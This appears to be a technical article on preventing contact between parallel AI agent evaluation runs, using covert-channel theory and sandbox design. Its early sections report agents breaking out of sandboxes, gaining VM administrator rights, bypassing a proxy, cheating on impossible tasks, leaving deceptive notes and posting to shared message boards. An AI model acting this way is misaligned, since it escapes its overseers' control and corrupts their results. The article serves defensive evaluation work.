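In *Incident Report*, a commentary on the case, Willison (2026) was surprised that UK AISI had used no network sandboxing, but found it entirely unsurprising that the agents then attacked real targets. Contact between runs should be no more surprising than those attacks, because runs with open internet access were never isolated from one another, however well the virtual machines worked.

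A diagram from UK AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, also lists a fake automated message left "for the next AI agent to read". The message falsely claimed that a malicious proposed change to a project's code had been approved, and anybody's agent might have read it. Notes from other runs can therefore mislead an agent as well as help it.

UK AISI, like OpenAI, discovered the contact indirectly. On July 28, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, and it found the messages when it reviewed the runs. Cleaning up was also harder than wiping a repository, because UK AISI does not own GitHub and had to work with the company to remove what the agent had left there.

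### Why the agents went looking

Broken tasks were involved at each stage of the OpenAI case. The agent that left the first file in May could not open the documents its task depended on, and the agent that left the first note was missing a file. The agent that started the main board in July had concluded that the flaw it was supposed to exploit could not lead to the flag. OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

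The number of impossible tasks may be higher than 198. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be exploited in the intended way. Both figures can be right if agents "solved" some of the impossible tasks by unintended means, which is plausible because OpenAI did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

Participation also varied with reasoning effort, which is how much reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent to do before it had to submit. OpenAI gave some agents far more than its public products allow, and found that agents that could work longer were more likely to probe their sandboxes and end up on the board. An agent with a large allowance has time to exhaust the permitted approaches and try others, and it has more time to come across the board by chance. OpenAI had also trained the internal research model to be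 highly persistent.

These causes are hard to separate. An agent that solves its task stops, while one with an impossible task can continue until its budget runs out, so agents with unsolved tasks would be over-represented on the board even if impossibility had no other effect. The agents' reasoning suggests it did, since many wrote that their task was impossible and then looked for ways to cheat. But the 93% figure alone doesn't show how much less contact there would have been if every task had been solvable.

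OpenAI calls the incident an outlier, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. This seems inconsistent with its own account of events, in which agents with broken tasks had already built one board in May and a second appeared within a day or so of the restart. The scale in July may have been exceptional, but the conditions behind it were not, since large evaluations often contain broken tasks and developers want their models to be persistent.

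One remedy is to confirm that every task can be solved by permitted means before giving it to an agent. Anthropic already asks its outside testers to do this, and UK AISI is adding its own checks. In some of UK AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it had to go out of scope to solve the challenge. The checks are worthwhile even when isolation is not a concern, because a broken task does not give useful results.

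Solvable tasks lower the pressure on agents to look for a workaround, but they don't remove it. UK AISI's agents sometimes acted out of scope even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. A task that a human expert can solve may still be too hard for the agent, and an evaluation meant to find the limit of a model's abilities has to include tasks that the model fails. Checking that a task is solvable is also difficult for tasks like ExploitGym's because, as METR points out, it isn't always easy to tell whether a vulnerability can be exploited.

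If OpenAI had removed all 198 unsolved tasks and changed nothing else, about 84 of the 1,200 participants (7%) would have remained, assuming they were divided in the same way as the tasks they discussed. That is more than the 53 agents that were posting three hours after the main board began. The 84 might not have started a board, because the agent that did so had given up on its own task. But contact requires only one agent to write and another to read, even if neither has given up on its task. In the fictional evaluation, an agent with a sound task still writes to the package mirror whenever it is the first to install a package.

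## Listing everything that two runs share

Testers cannot close or test a channel they don't know about. A list of what runs share can start with the four shared services in the coding evaluation, but it also needs to include resources that nobody set up as a service, such as folders on the host machine and the program that scores the runs. For each resource, the list needs to record which of a run's actions change it and which actions reveal its state to another run.

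### Confinement, storage channels and timing channels

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run an untrusted program on private data without the program passing that data to the program's owner. The program could write the data to a permanent file, leave it in a temporary file for the owner to check, send it in a message, or encode it in the bill for its services, in file locks, or in how much it slows the machine down. Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent all of this, but Lampson considered that impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak data. It would be just as impractical for agents, because a run that could call nothing outside its sandbox could not get the model's next message. Lampson's program deliberately leaks data to an owner who is waiting for it, but runs can also come into contact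 by accident, so testers have at least as many routes to consider.

Later work sorts these routes into storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, one run changes data and another detects the change, as with a file on the git server. In a timing channel, one run changes how long something takes for another, for example by keeping a shared processor busy, and the other run needs a clock to notice. Storage channels are usually the greater worry in an evaluation because they can hold whole files for hours until another run reads them, while a delay can only be detected as it happens.

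Timing channels can carry text too, if both sides cooperate. Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, describes a demonstration in which text typed into one process appeared in another a little later, with occasional stray characters. The two processes communicated through their effects on the machine's memory management.

### Kemmerer's matrix

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) describes how to search for channels using a table. Each row is an attribute of a shared resource, and each column is an operation that someone can perform. The tester writes M in a cell if the operation modifies the attribute, and R if the operation references it, meaning that the attribute affects what the operation does or returns. The tester can discard any row that has no M, because the attribute never changes, or no R, because it never affects anyone. Any row with both marks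 is a candidate channel.

One resource usually needs several rows, because different operations reveal different things about it. In the small example in UT Austin's *Detecting Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides, a file's existence has its own row, separate from its size. For the package mirror, assuming that it refuses uploads, the matrix might look like this:

| Attribute of the mirror | Install a package | List stored packages |
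|---|---|---|
| Code inside a given package version | R | |
| Which packages the mirror has stored | R, M | R |
| Time the mirror takes to answer | R, M | R, M |

The code inside a package has no M mark, so runs cannot use it to affect one another. The set of stored packages has both marks and is a storage channel. The response time also has both marks and is a timing channel.

One run can also affect another through an intermediate step. Suppose runs cannot read the log collector, but every night a script copies error messages from it into a repository on the git server. One run's output can then reach another run, although no single operation by an agent connects the two. To cover such cases, Kemmerer adds indirect marks. If operation X references an attribute that operation Y modifies, X also gets an R for everything that Y references, and the tester repeats this until no new marks appear.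 For an evaluation, this works only if the harness, the grader and the testers' own scripts also have columns.

The indirect marks produce many false candidates, which someone has to check by hand. Kemmerer's worked example was a small file system with eight operations. Five attributes had both marks, and checking them left two potential channels. One was whether anybody had a file open. A process allowed only to read the file could open it, and a process allowed only to write to it would then fail when it tried to lock the file.

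Kemmerer's method counts a channel only if the sender and receiver have some way to start communicating and to take turns. Testers should drop both requirements when they use it on agents, because accidental contact between runs needs neither. They should count a channel whenever one run can change an attribute and another can detect the change.

The other change is that testers should treat every run as a separate user, whatever account it logs in with. Kemmerer was looking for hidden channels, so he ignored any between processes that the access rules already allowed to communicate. In OpenAI's case, many runs used the same credential, and the access rules allowed them to communicate. Applied literally, Kemmerer's method would have dismissed the package repository.

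UT Austin's slides restrict the matrix to storage channels, although Kemmerer also used it to find a timing channel. The matrix can show that two runs share something whose speed varies, but someone still has to measure how much it varies. Kemmerer recommends estimating each channel's capacity before deciding whether to block it, add noise or ignore it. On one real system, a secure network front end, the largest channel had a capacity of 5,000 bits per second and a typical channel had 20. The designers then changed the system. Even 20 bits per second is about 9,000 characters an hour, or several pages of text. Kemmerer adds that noise would make the real rates much lower.

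### The matrix for 2,000 runs

The table below applies the method to the coding evaluation, with one row per resource to keep it short. It also includes four resources that the coding evaluation does not have but many other evaluations have: a web cache, live task targets, agent memory and outside websites.

| Resource | What changes it | What reveals the change to another run, or alters its score | Kind of channel |
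|---|---|---|---|
| Mounted folders | Saving, renaming or deleting a file | Listing the folder or opening the file | Storage |
| Image and build caches | A build or download that the host keeps | A later build that reuses the stored result | Storage and timing |
| Package mirror | The first installation of a package | Listing packages, or a faster installation | Storage and timing |
| Web cache | The first request for a page | A later request that returns the stored copy | Storage and timing |
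| Git server | Pushing a commit or creating a branch | Fetching, or listing branches | Storage |
| Log collector | Any output, which takes up disk space | Errors or delays once the disk is full | Storage and timing |
| Grader | Files or processes that a submission leaves behind | A later score, or feedback to a later run | Storage and timing |
| Task targets | Altering or crashing the target | Connecting to the target | Storage and timing |
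| Credentials and quotas | Using up an allowance, or changing a password | A refused or delayed request | Storage and timing |
| Agent memory | Saving a note or a learned skill | Loading the memory at the start of a run | Storage |
| Model API | Any request, or anything stored under the account | The speed and sometimes the content of replies | Storage and timing |
| Outside websites | Posting, registering and sometimes searching | Visiting or searching | Storage and timing |

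Each of these counts as a channel until the testers show that no run can make the change or that no other run can detect it. For example, the mounted folders are no longer a channel if the testers give every run its own folder and no run can open or list another's.

The log collector's free disk space is a separate attribute from the logs it stores. Agents cannot read the logs, but every run reduces the free space and may notice when it reaches zero. Kemmerer gives a similar warning about finite resources in general. If a limited number of processes can have a file open at once, one process can cause an error for another by taking the last place.

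The definition of isolation concerns only what a run observes, so it does not quite cover the grader. If one submission leaves a broken file in a grading environment that the testers reuse, the file can change the next run's score after that run has finished. *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) uses a broader condition, that one run must not change another's relevant starting conditions or its outcome. The broader condition is better for an inventory because testers using the narrower one might leave out the grader.

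Going through the rows also shows testers how much of their setup they have isolated. In *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that work over several sessions, each agent's container can write to only one folder outside itself, the one for the current task. The paper claims isolation only for the file system. It acknowledges that the container has a network connection, which it needs to reach the model, and that only an instruction in the prompt restricts other network calls. The paper is mainly concerned with agents finding hidden benchmark files, not with contact between runs, but a reader could still use its description to mark the mounted folders as closed and every row involving the network as open.

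### Why a read-only service can still be writable

Administrators call a package mirror read-only if its users cannot upload or delete packages. That describes which requests the mirror accepts, but not what it does when it handles them. Suppose run A asks for a package that nobody has requested before:

1. The mirror looks for the package in its own storage and doesn't find it.
2. It downloads the package from the public registry.
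3. It stores a copy and sends the package to A.

A's request changed the mirror's state, even though it was only a read. If run B requests the same package, the mirror will respond sooner, and B may also notice the new package in the mirror's contents, as OpenAI's agents could.

A cache can also change what B receives, even if B never looks at a list. Many caches store a package's latest version number for some hours. If A requests it at 9:00 and a new version comes out at 9:30, B may still get the old version at 10:00, when it would have got the new one without A's request. Some caches also store failures, so if A requests something that does not exist yet, B may receive "not found" even after it appears. And since caches have limited space, a run that makes many requests can push out entries that other runs would have used.

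Kemmerer advises analysts of program code to consider the side effects of every operation, because a program may change stored data without containing any explicit instruction to do so. This can happen, for instance, when the operating system has to load part of the program's memory from disk. For an agent evaluation, a service counts as read-only if no run can detect afterwards whether a request took place. A package mirror can come close to this, apart from its response times, only if it serves a fixed set of packages from its own disk rather than fetching them on demand.

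A web cache has the same problem, and its contents are less predictable because web pages change more often than published package versions. OpenAI gave some of its workloads a web cache as well as the package repository, so the evaluation and training runs that used the cache had, at least in principle, one more resource to list.

### Documented cases of accidental contact

The git history that gave Claude an unfair advantage shows why a repository needs more than one row. Git keeps the committed versions of a project, so an earlier attempt's solution can remain in the history even after someone restores the current files to their starting state or deletes the solution in a new commit. A tester who checks only the current files would miss it. Anthropic says this happened on some tasks, but doesn't say how the history survived from one attempt to the next or how much it raised the scores.

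Benchmarks built on simulated websites often have a database that several tasks can change. Anthropic mentions WebArena, in which the grader may look in a site's database to confirm that the agent placed an order. If two runs share that database, an order placed in one might satisfy the check for the other or use up the last item in stock.

*The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), which describes a common interface for web agent benchmarks, tells users of VisualWebArena to reset its containers before each new agent evaluation. Some tasks need an additional reset of one container. Taken literally, these instructions mean that runs within an evaluation share the same database most of the time. WorkArena, a benchmark on the business platform ServiceNow, reportedly prevents collisions between parallel runs by design.

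The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) includes clearing all old data and state before starting a new task. This is sensible, but it assumes that no other run is in progress. With 200 runs in progress, clearing the shared git server for one of them would delete the work of the other 199.

Live websites are worse, because testers cannot reset them. *Fara-7B* (2025), on a small model that operates a web browser, describes tests that ran many jobs in parallel on real sites. The sites changed from day to day, and the developers had to drop about 48 impossible tasks from one benchmark and update the dates in another 50. These changes also make contact between runs hard to detect. If run B gets a different page than run A did, the cause may be run A, the site's owner or any other visitor.

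A run can leave text on a public website without posting anything. Some sites create a lasting public page for each search. If an agent types a guess about its task into the search box of such a site, it publishes the guess, and a later run may find it through a search engine. The later run may also mistake the page for independent evidence, because the page may not show that another agent wrote the query.

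*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem, in which search agents retrieve pages that contain a test question and its answer. This is leaked test data rather than contact between runs, but it suggests that agents searching for help with a task will find pages about that task, which could include a preserved query.

Sometimes testers connect runs intentionally. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) compares web agents that save lessons from earlier tasks with a simpler agent that saves nothing. The agents with memory have to do their tasks one after another, because each task may use what the last one produced. If a website fails during one task, every later task starts with a poorer memory. The researchers reran such tasks immediately, so that any lessons could still be added to the memory. With the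 simpler agent, they could rerun a failed task at any time without affecting the others.

Runs can legitimately share memory if the purpose is to test learning across tasks. If someone switches on a memory feature and then counts the runs as separate attempts, the shared memory is accidental contact between them.

### The model API

All 2,000 runs send requests to the same model API, and they still share it when each run has its own container. Unlike the other shared resources, the API is usually under the provider's control, and testers can see little of how it works. Four of its features deserve separate treatment because they differ greatly in how much information they can carry between runs.

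**Stored data.** Some providers can keep files, conversations or notes under a customer's account. If all runs use one account and the harness gives agents a tool that reads and writes this data, the runs effectively share a folder, which is a storage channel that can carry any text. In the coding evaluation, the harness sends only the current run's transcript with each request, so this channel should not exist unless somebody has enabled a memory feature.

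**Prompt caches.** A model has to process the whole prompt before it can generate a reply. Providers often save the intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt, so that a later request that begins with the same text takes less time. The four attempts at one task begin with the same instructions, so the first may well speed up the other three. A properly working cache doesn't put any of A's text into B's reply. At most, B can guess how another prompt begins, send the same text, and learn from the delay whether someone recently sent it.

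An agent doesn't see how long the model takes, since the transcript doesn't normally include this. It can estimate the time by checking the sandbox's clock in successive commands, but the estimate will include other delays. Auditors outside a provider can time requests much more precisely, and have detected caches shared between customers this way. For ordinary agents, a prompt cache mostly causes small timing differences. Two cooperating agents could in principle communicate through it, but any of the storage channels in the table would be far easier to use.

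**Batching.** Providers process requests from several users together in a batch. The size of the batch can affect the order in which the computer adds numbers, which slightly changes how the results are rounded. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then be quite different. B's reply can therefore depend on whether A sent a request at the same moment, which violates the strict definition of isolation.

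An agent probably can't learn anything from batching, because B sees only one reply and can't know what it would have received in a different batch. If the provider serves other customers on the same machines, their requests also affect the batch. In practice batching only adds noise, which testers should expect when they compare two runs. A difference in wording between two of B's transcripts doesn't by itself mean that A's actions reached B.

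**Quotas.** Providers limit how many requests or how much text an account can send per minute. If all runs draw on one allowance, a busy run can delay the others or cause their requests to fail. A run can learn very little from a refused request, only that something has used up the allowance, but its score can suffer more if it waits so long that it reaches its time limit.

Lampson points out that a program can reliably send information through a noisy channel however small its effect on the system is, as long as the effect isn't zero. Calling batching "noise" is therefore a judgement that agents are unlikely to communicate through it. Testers who need isolation to hold even when agents try to communicate would have to ask the provider for separate capacity or run the model themselves.

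### What the list leaves out

The matrix finds channels only in resources that someone thought to list. Kemmerer says it increases confidence that the analyst has found every channel but does not guarantee it. Lampson doubted that any rigorous way exists to find them all in even a moderately complex system.

The twelve rows above omit the host's processor and memory, which up to 200 containers may be using at once. Kemmerer notes that processes sharing a processor always share at least its response time. The rows also omit operations that have started but not finished.

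Casheekar and Tangirala tested such unfinished operations in a small experiment. They replayed fixed tool calls, without a model, in pairs of runs that used the same service. Run A requested a change to a stored value and ended before the service had made it. Run B then started with a fresh environment and set the value it needed, but A's change arrived afterwards and replaced it. This happened in all 150 pairs where the service was set to wait before making the change, and B received a failing score in all of them. In the other 50 pairs, A's change took effect at once, so B overwrote it. When A and B stored their values under different names, B's score never changed.

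The researchers designed the delay and the sharing, so these figures don't show how often this happens in real evaluations. But a tester could have listed the service, reset it between runs and still missed the problem, because the reset came before A's change took effect. Casheekar and Tangirala also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks and found that it mentioned resetting or deliberately keeping state more often than unfinished operations.

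Testers are less likely to miss something if they start from what an agent can observe. Everything that reaches an agent comes through its prompt or the output of a tool, so testers can trace where each tool's output comes from. Output from the command line, for example, can depend on the container's files, the host's processor and any address the container can reach. Testers should get those addresses from the network configuration in force, not from a design document. They should also trace what the service at each address can itself reach. OpenAI intended its evaluation sandboxes to be cut off from the internet, but agents reached outside websites through the package repository.

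Dividing a resource into finer attributes can also create false confidence. With a single row for the package repository, OpenAI would have had to treat it as a channel, even if it hadn't anticipated the places where agents later left messages. With a more detailed matrix, the testers could have listed uploads, which they might block, but overlooked the folders that an installation can create, and wrongly concluded that the repository wasn't a channel. It is safer to start with one row per service and divide it only when there is evidence that the new rows cover everything a run can change.

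An inventory also goes out of date. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, lists preventing the reuse of state between attempts among its most valuable repairs. It also calls for a new audit whenever the task image, harness, grader or scoring rule changes. Kemmerer likewise expected analysts to update the matrix whenever the system changed. In the coding evaluation, even a small convenience such as a shared download folder would add a row to the table and connect all 2,000 runs.

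## Building runs that share nothing they can write to

Testers can close a channel by stopping every run from changing the resource, or by stopping other runs from observing the change. The simplest way is often to give each run its own copy. This takes little work for files, more for machines, and the most for services outside the sandbox, where the agents at OpenAI and UK AISI came into contact.

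### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

Containers share a kernel, which normally keeps them from seeing one another's files and processes, but a flaw in the kernel or the container software can break this separation. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* warns that a malicious customer could then read another customer's data in memory or on disk. One run could read another's data in the same way. Giving the agent an account without administrator rights adds little protection, since UK AISI warns that a capable model may get those rights inside its container. Inspect doesn't check whether the host has its security updates.

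gVisor puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles most of the container's requests to the operating system itself, according to Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox*, so the agent's programs have little direct access to the host kernel. The price is slower system calls and the occasional program that doesn't work.

A small virtual machine gives each run its own kernel. Firecracker starts such machines quickly, and Kata runs ordinary containers inside them. To reach another run directly, an agent would have to break through the software that separates the virtual machines, which is usually harder than breaking out of a container. But the host needs hardware support for virtualization. According to a guide by Coproduct, Firecracker with Kata needs either physical servers or cloud machines that allow one virtual machine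 to run inside another.

A virtual machine separates runs only if each run has its own. OpenAI reports that on July 9, two of its agents independently became administrators of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. It doesn't say whether other runs were using the same machine. If they were, the two agents could probably have read and changed those runs' files.

With all three options, runs still compete for the host's processor and memory unless testers reserve a fixed share for each run. None of the options affects what runs can do through a network service they share.

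### A fresh set of files for each run

A container image consists of read-only layers, and each container adds a private writable layer on top. Hundreds of runs can therefore use one image without changing it, and deleting a container deletes everything its agent wrote to that layer. Testers should specify the image by its digest, a hash that identifies its exact contents, because the publisher can move a tag such as "python:3.12-bookworm" to a different image halfway through an evaluation.

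Building every image in advance means the runs don't share a build cache. Inspect has an option that skips building and stops with an error if an image is missing. If the agents have to build images, each run needs its own copy of the Docker software. Docker's sandboxes for coding agents, which are small virtual machines, each have their own copy.

Inspect blocks mounts that let a sandbox write to the host. UK AISI's reason is that an agent with write access could edit the configuration file for later runs and give them more privileges than the testers intended. It could also plant a link that exposes other host files to a later run.

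Testers can instead copy input files into each sandbox or mount a folder read-only. Inspect also allows writable Docker-managed storage, but requires an explicit override if the storage has a custom name. Docker normally creates separate storage for each run, but a fixed name could give every run the same storage. These checks cover only mounts, so a container with special privileges or access to the host's Docker software can still change the host.

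### No route from one run to another

A network that denies by default permits only the connections that testers have listed. In Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, a container can instead make any outgoing connection until a network policy applies to it, as Red Hat's *Guide to Kubernetes egress network policies* explains. FalkorDB's *Network policy* warns that some clusters accept even correct policies without enforcing them, because their networking software doesn't support the feature. On such a cluster, a tester who read only the configuration would wrongly conclude that the network kept the runs separate.

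Blocking internet access does not stop runs from reaching each other, so separating them takes additional network rules. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes these rules for Hawk, its platform for running Inspect evaluations on Kubernetes. By default, a sandbox can reach only the other containers in its own run and the cluster's name server. The rules filter outgoing traffic, and METR cautions that the area of the cluster where all the sandboxes run is not itself a boundary. A second set of rules that filters incoming traffic would protect against mistakes in the first. Runs also still share the name server, and name servers usually cache answers, so it belongs in the inventory. Testers can cut off a container's access to it by turning off the container's network entirely.

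A single Docker setting can connect runs to each other. If a configuration file doesn't mention the network mode, each run's containers get a network of their own, with internet access. If the file sets the mode to "bridge", the containers join a built-in network that other runs on the same machine may be using.

Isolation should be enforced outside the sandbox, because an agent that gains administrator access inside it can change any rules set there. A proxy, a program that forwards permitted requests, also needs a firewall that blocks every other route, or the agent can go around it. The UK AI Security Institute once put a proxy in front of an agent to hide the institute's identity, and the agent bypassed it and connected directly to outside services. In one of Hawk's settings, the virtual machine has no network card, and its traffic can leave only through a proxy on the host.

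Runs can still communicate through permitted traffic. Hawk's proxy normally accepts only request types meant for reading from the hosts that testers name, with special handling that lets agents copy code from GitHub but not push to it. METR notes that this doesn't limit what data an agent can put in a request's address, or what the host does with the request. If a website records requests where visitors can see them, two runs that can reach it can pass information to each other.

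### One identity per run, and no model key in the sandbox

If every run has its own credential, a service can give each run a private area, limit its usage and record what it did. The credential should expire when the run ends. For the 2,000-run evaluation, this means issuing and revoking 2,000 credentials automatically, which takes some work to set up but little to operate. Separate credentials alone don't isolate runs, because a service may show all its users the same data.

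The agent doesn't need the model API key, so the key can stay outside the sandbox. In Hawk, the harness makes all the calls to the model, and the sandbox has neither the key nor the address of the gateway that forwards the calls. This is easy in Inspect because the harness already runs outside the sandbox.

An agent can run inside or outside the task's container. Harbor, a harness from the team behind Terminal-Bench, supports both arrangements and installs most agents inside. Its documentation shows the API key passed to such an agent as an environment variable, which programs in the container can usually read. If 200 runs hold the same key, they can exchange files through any storage the provider offers its customers, even if the harness never enabled a memory feature.

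A proxy outside the sandbox can solve this by adding the key to each permitted request. It should permit only requests for the model's next message, because otherwise an agent could use the rest of the account without seeing the key.

### Four designs for a supporting service

The package mirror in the 2,000-run evaluation shows how much the choice of design matters. It currently keeps a copy of whatever any run requests.

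The testers could remove the mirror and install everything a task might need in that task's image. Runs would then share only the images, which they cannot change. Testers can learn what one approach needs from a reference solution, and more from a few pilot runs, but some agent will still want a library that nobody foresaw. That agent then has to solve the task another way, so the score measures something slightly different. The images also take longer to prepare, but testers can prepare each one once and use it for all four attempts at the task.

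Alternatively, each run could have its own mirror, in a second container that only that run can reach. Inspect can start this container as part of the run's sandbox. The agent can upload files to the mirror, create folders or crash it without affecting other runs, so this design suits services that agents have to write to. If each mirror needed half a gigabyte of memory, 200 simultaneous runs would need 100 gigabytes for their mirrors.

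Even with a separate mirror for each of the 200 runs, isolation depends on where the mirrors get their packages. If they all fetch through a common cache, one run's request can still speed up another's, so the runs still share a channel. If each mirror fetches directly from the public registry, every run is connected to a machine with internet access, and a flaw in the mirror could let the agent reach the internet too. Each mirror should therefore start with its packages already loaded and have no outside connection.

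In the third design, all runs use one frozen snapshot. Before the evaluation, the testers copy a fixed set of packages to disk, as they stood on one date, and a simple file server provides them. If a run requests anything else, the server returns an error without fetching the package or recording the request. The testers also have to disable uploads and any visible download counts or access times. In Kemmerer's matrix, the row for stored packages then has an R but no M, so stored packages are no longer a candidate channel. The row for response time still has both, because one busy run can slow the server for the other 199.

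An agent that exploited a flaw in the server could still break this isolation by keeping notes in the server's memory, even if the disk were read-only. The testers can avoid this by mounting the packages in each container as a read-only folder, since Python's package installer can install from a folder. Runs could then affect each other only through the load on the disk. This approach takes storage and requires the testers to choose the packages, and it leaves out anything published after the chosen date. However, every run has the same versions, which makes the scores easier to reproduce.

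The last design keeps the shared live mirror and adds access rules. Each run gets its own account, may download but not upload, and can send only certain types of request. This is the easiest design to introduce, and agents get current packages. However, installing a package for the first time still changes what the mirror has stored. OpenAI's fixes of July 5 and 6 were access rules like these, and agents had a new message board by July 8. The rules isolate runs only if the testers know every way a request can change the service, and the testers have to check again after each software update.

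| Design of the mirror | What one run can still do to another through it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Nothing | Agents cannot install anything unforeseen |
| One per run, loaded in advance | Slow it down, if the mirrors share a machine | Up to 200 mirrors at once |
| Frozen snapshot on a server | Slow or crash the server, or leave data there by exploiting a flaw | Choosing and storing packages, which then go out of date |
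| Frozen snapshot in a read-only folder | Slow the disk | The same, plus setting up the mounts |
| Shared and live, with access rules | Change stored packages and version information, or do anything the rules overlook | Repeated checking of a complicated service |

The read-only folder is probably the best choice for this mirror. It needs no extra service during the runs, and it is easy to show that it isolates them because no run can change it. A shared live mirror makes sense only if the task requires packages that appear during the evaluation.

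The other services need different designs. Agents have to push changes to the git server, so each run should have its own server with only the repository for its task. The containers don't need the log collector, because the harness already receives the output of every command. Testers can replace a web cache with a snapshot of the pages the tasks need. For a website with a database, they can freeze one copy and give each run a writable clone of it.

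The grader should start fresh for each submission and run where the agent can't access it. Hawk can switch off the network for a single container, such as one that holds hidden tests, while the harness still reads and writes that container's files by another route. Runs have to share the model API unless testers run the model themselves. Testers who use a shared API should disable data storage and keep enough spare quota that one run doesn't delay another.

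### Teardown, retries and reused machines

Separate copies are useful only if testers dispose of them. When a run ends, the harness should revoke its credentials, stop all its processes and then delete its containers and storage. Deleting a run's own service also discards any requests the service hadn't finished, so the delayed changes in Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment would not have taken effect. With a shared service, the harness would have to cancel those requests or wait for them to finish.

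Inspect removes containers and networks automatically when a task finishes. If something interrupts the cleanup, or a tester turns it off to debug an agent, the containers and networks remain until someone removes them with a separate command. Daytona, a cloud service that can host Inspect's sandboxes, doesn't automatically delete stopped sandboxes by default, according to Meridian Labs. A leftover container that is still running with network access can keep changing things after its run has been scored, but one that nothing can reach isn't a channel between runs.

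Earlier attempts can also affect retries. Inspect may retry a timed-out command up to twice, and UK AISI advises turning this off for commands whose first attempt could affect the second. Because these retries happen within one run, they can cause errors but don't let one run affect another. But if the harness repeats a whole run after a crash, the agent can find the previous attempt's work in the git repository. The new attempt should have a new sandbox, new credentials and new copies of its services, as a separate run would.

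Some platforms start sandboxes in advance so that runs don't have to wait. In Cloudfleet's *Agent Sandbox*, an application claims a waiting sandbox and deletes the claim when it finishes. Starting a sandbox early doesn't weaken isolation, but reusing it for another run does, even if a script cleans it in between. Testers should confirm that the platform destroys each sandbox after use. They should also replace the host if anything suggests an agent took control of it, because every later run on that host would depend on files the agent could have changed.

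### What common harnesses do by default

Harnesses generally give each run its own container, but their network defaults differ a great deal.

| Setup | Network access if the tester specifies nothing more |
|---|---|
| Inspect with Docker, no configuration file | None |
| Inspect with Docker, tester's own configuration file | Internet |
| Inspect on Kubernetes through Hawk | Only the run's own containers and the name server |
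| Inspect on Daytona | Network blocking is off |
| Harbor | Internet |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. If a tester supplies no configuration, Inspect generates one that switches the network off. If the tester writes one without network settings, perhaps only to raise a memory limit, it replaces the generated file completely, and Docker's default connects every run to the internet.

Moving a configuration file between platforms can also change its effect. A Docker configuration with no network setting allows internet access on an ordinary machine but not in Hawk. Meridian Labs states that on Modal, another cloud service, the setting "none" blocks the network and any other value opens it completely.

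On Kubernetes, testers also have to check which kind of sandbox they are getting. The standard configuration uses gVisor for containers it creates, but if the task's author defines the container without naming a sandbox type, it normally runs without gVisor and shares the host's kernel. Hawk has a stricter level that runs every task under gVisor or in a virtual machine. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect k8s sandbox*, the institute's Kubernetes plugin may need adapting to other organisations' clusters. A guarantee that holds on one cluster may therefore not hold on another.

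Harbor allows public internet access by default. Documentation from Tensorlake, a cloud provider that Harbor supports, confirms this. A task's author can instead choose no network access or a list of permitted hosts. Harbor's *Network Policy* also describes separate rules for different phases, so the harness can install the agent with internet access and cut off that access before the agent starts work. If the provider can't enforce the requested mode, Harbor doesn't start the run, which is much safer than running with a weaker rule and a warning that people may miss.

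Several providers can enforce a list of permitted hosts only for tasks with a single container, which makes it harder to combine such a list with a separate mirror for each run. The lists also restrict only which hosts a run can reach, not what it does there, so runs can still pass data to each other through a permitted host that accepts uploads.

SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, depends even more on the surrounding setup. Its harness runs tests on finished code changes, while other software runs the agent that wrote them. An example configuration from NVIDIA gives each SWE-bench task its own image and connects the containers to a bridge network, whereas its example for a simpler coding test has no network. A reader told only that someone "used the SWE-bench harness" therefore learns little about whether the agents were isolated while they worked.

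### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

After the July incident, OpenAI began requiring high-risk or untrusted model code to run in virtual-machine sandboxes. Two independent layers now restrict network access, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, so a mistake in one alone shouldn't open a route. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that this code can still reach.

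Those last three measures differ greatly in strength. Isolating a service could mean giving each run its own, while restricting it is what OpenAI tried in early July. OpenAI doesn't state which services it treated in which way. High-risk workloads may still use a cached internet service for specific purposes. This service resembles the frozen snapshot if its contents are fixed, but runs could communicate through it if their requests can add pages. It isn't clear from OpenAI's description which is the case. Most of the changes are designed to stop agents from reaching other systems, so they are better evidence of containment than of isolation between runs.

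Anthropic sets a simpler default for its outside testers. Cyber evaluations should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model's API. API keys stay outside the environment, and testers verify the configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic also applies these practices internally and has moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to stronger isolation.

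Anthropic wrote this default for containment, but it would also remove most channels between runs, since it rules out a shared package mirror, git server or web cache outside the environment. It doesn't explicitly require a separate environment for each run, so a tester could put 200 containers and a shared file server inside one sealed environment and appear to meet the default, even though the runs would still be connected.

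Verifying every time is worth the trouble. Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations and found that models had made use of various misconfigured sandboxes, though none of these cases compromised outside systems. METR likewise advises checking the final network rules before a sensitive run, because Hawk doesn't yet test them automatically.

### Realism and cost

Strict isolation can make a task less like the work it is meant to represent. Programmers install packages and read current documentation, so an agent confined to a fixed set of packages may fail for reasons that would never arise in practice. Many of the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations also require outside services that the institute doesn't control.

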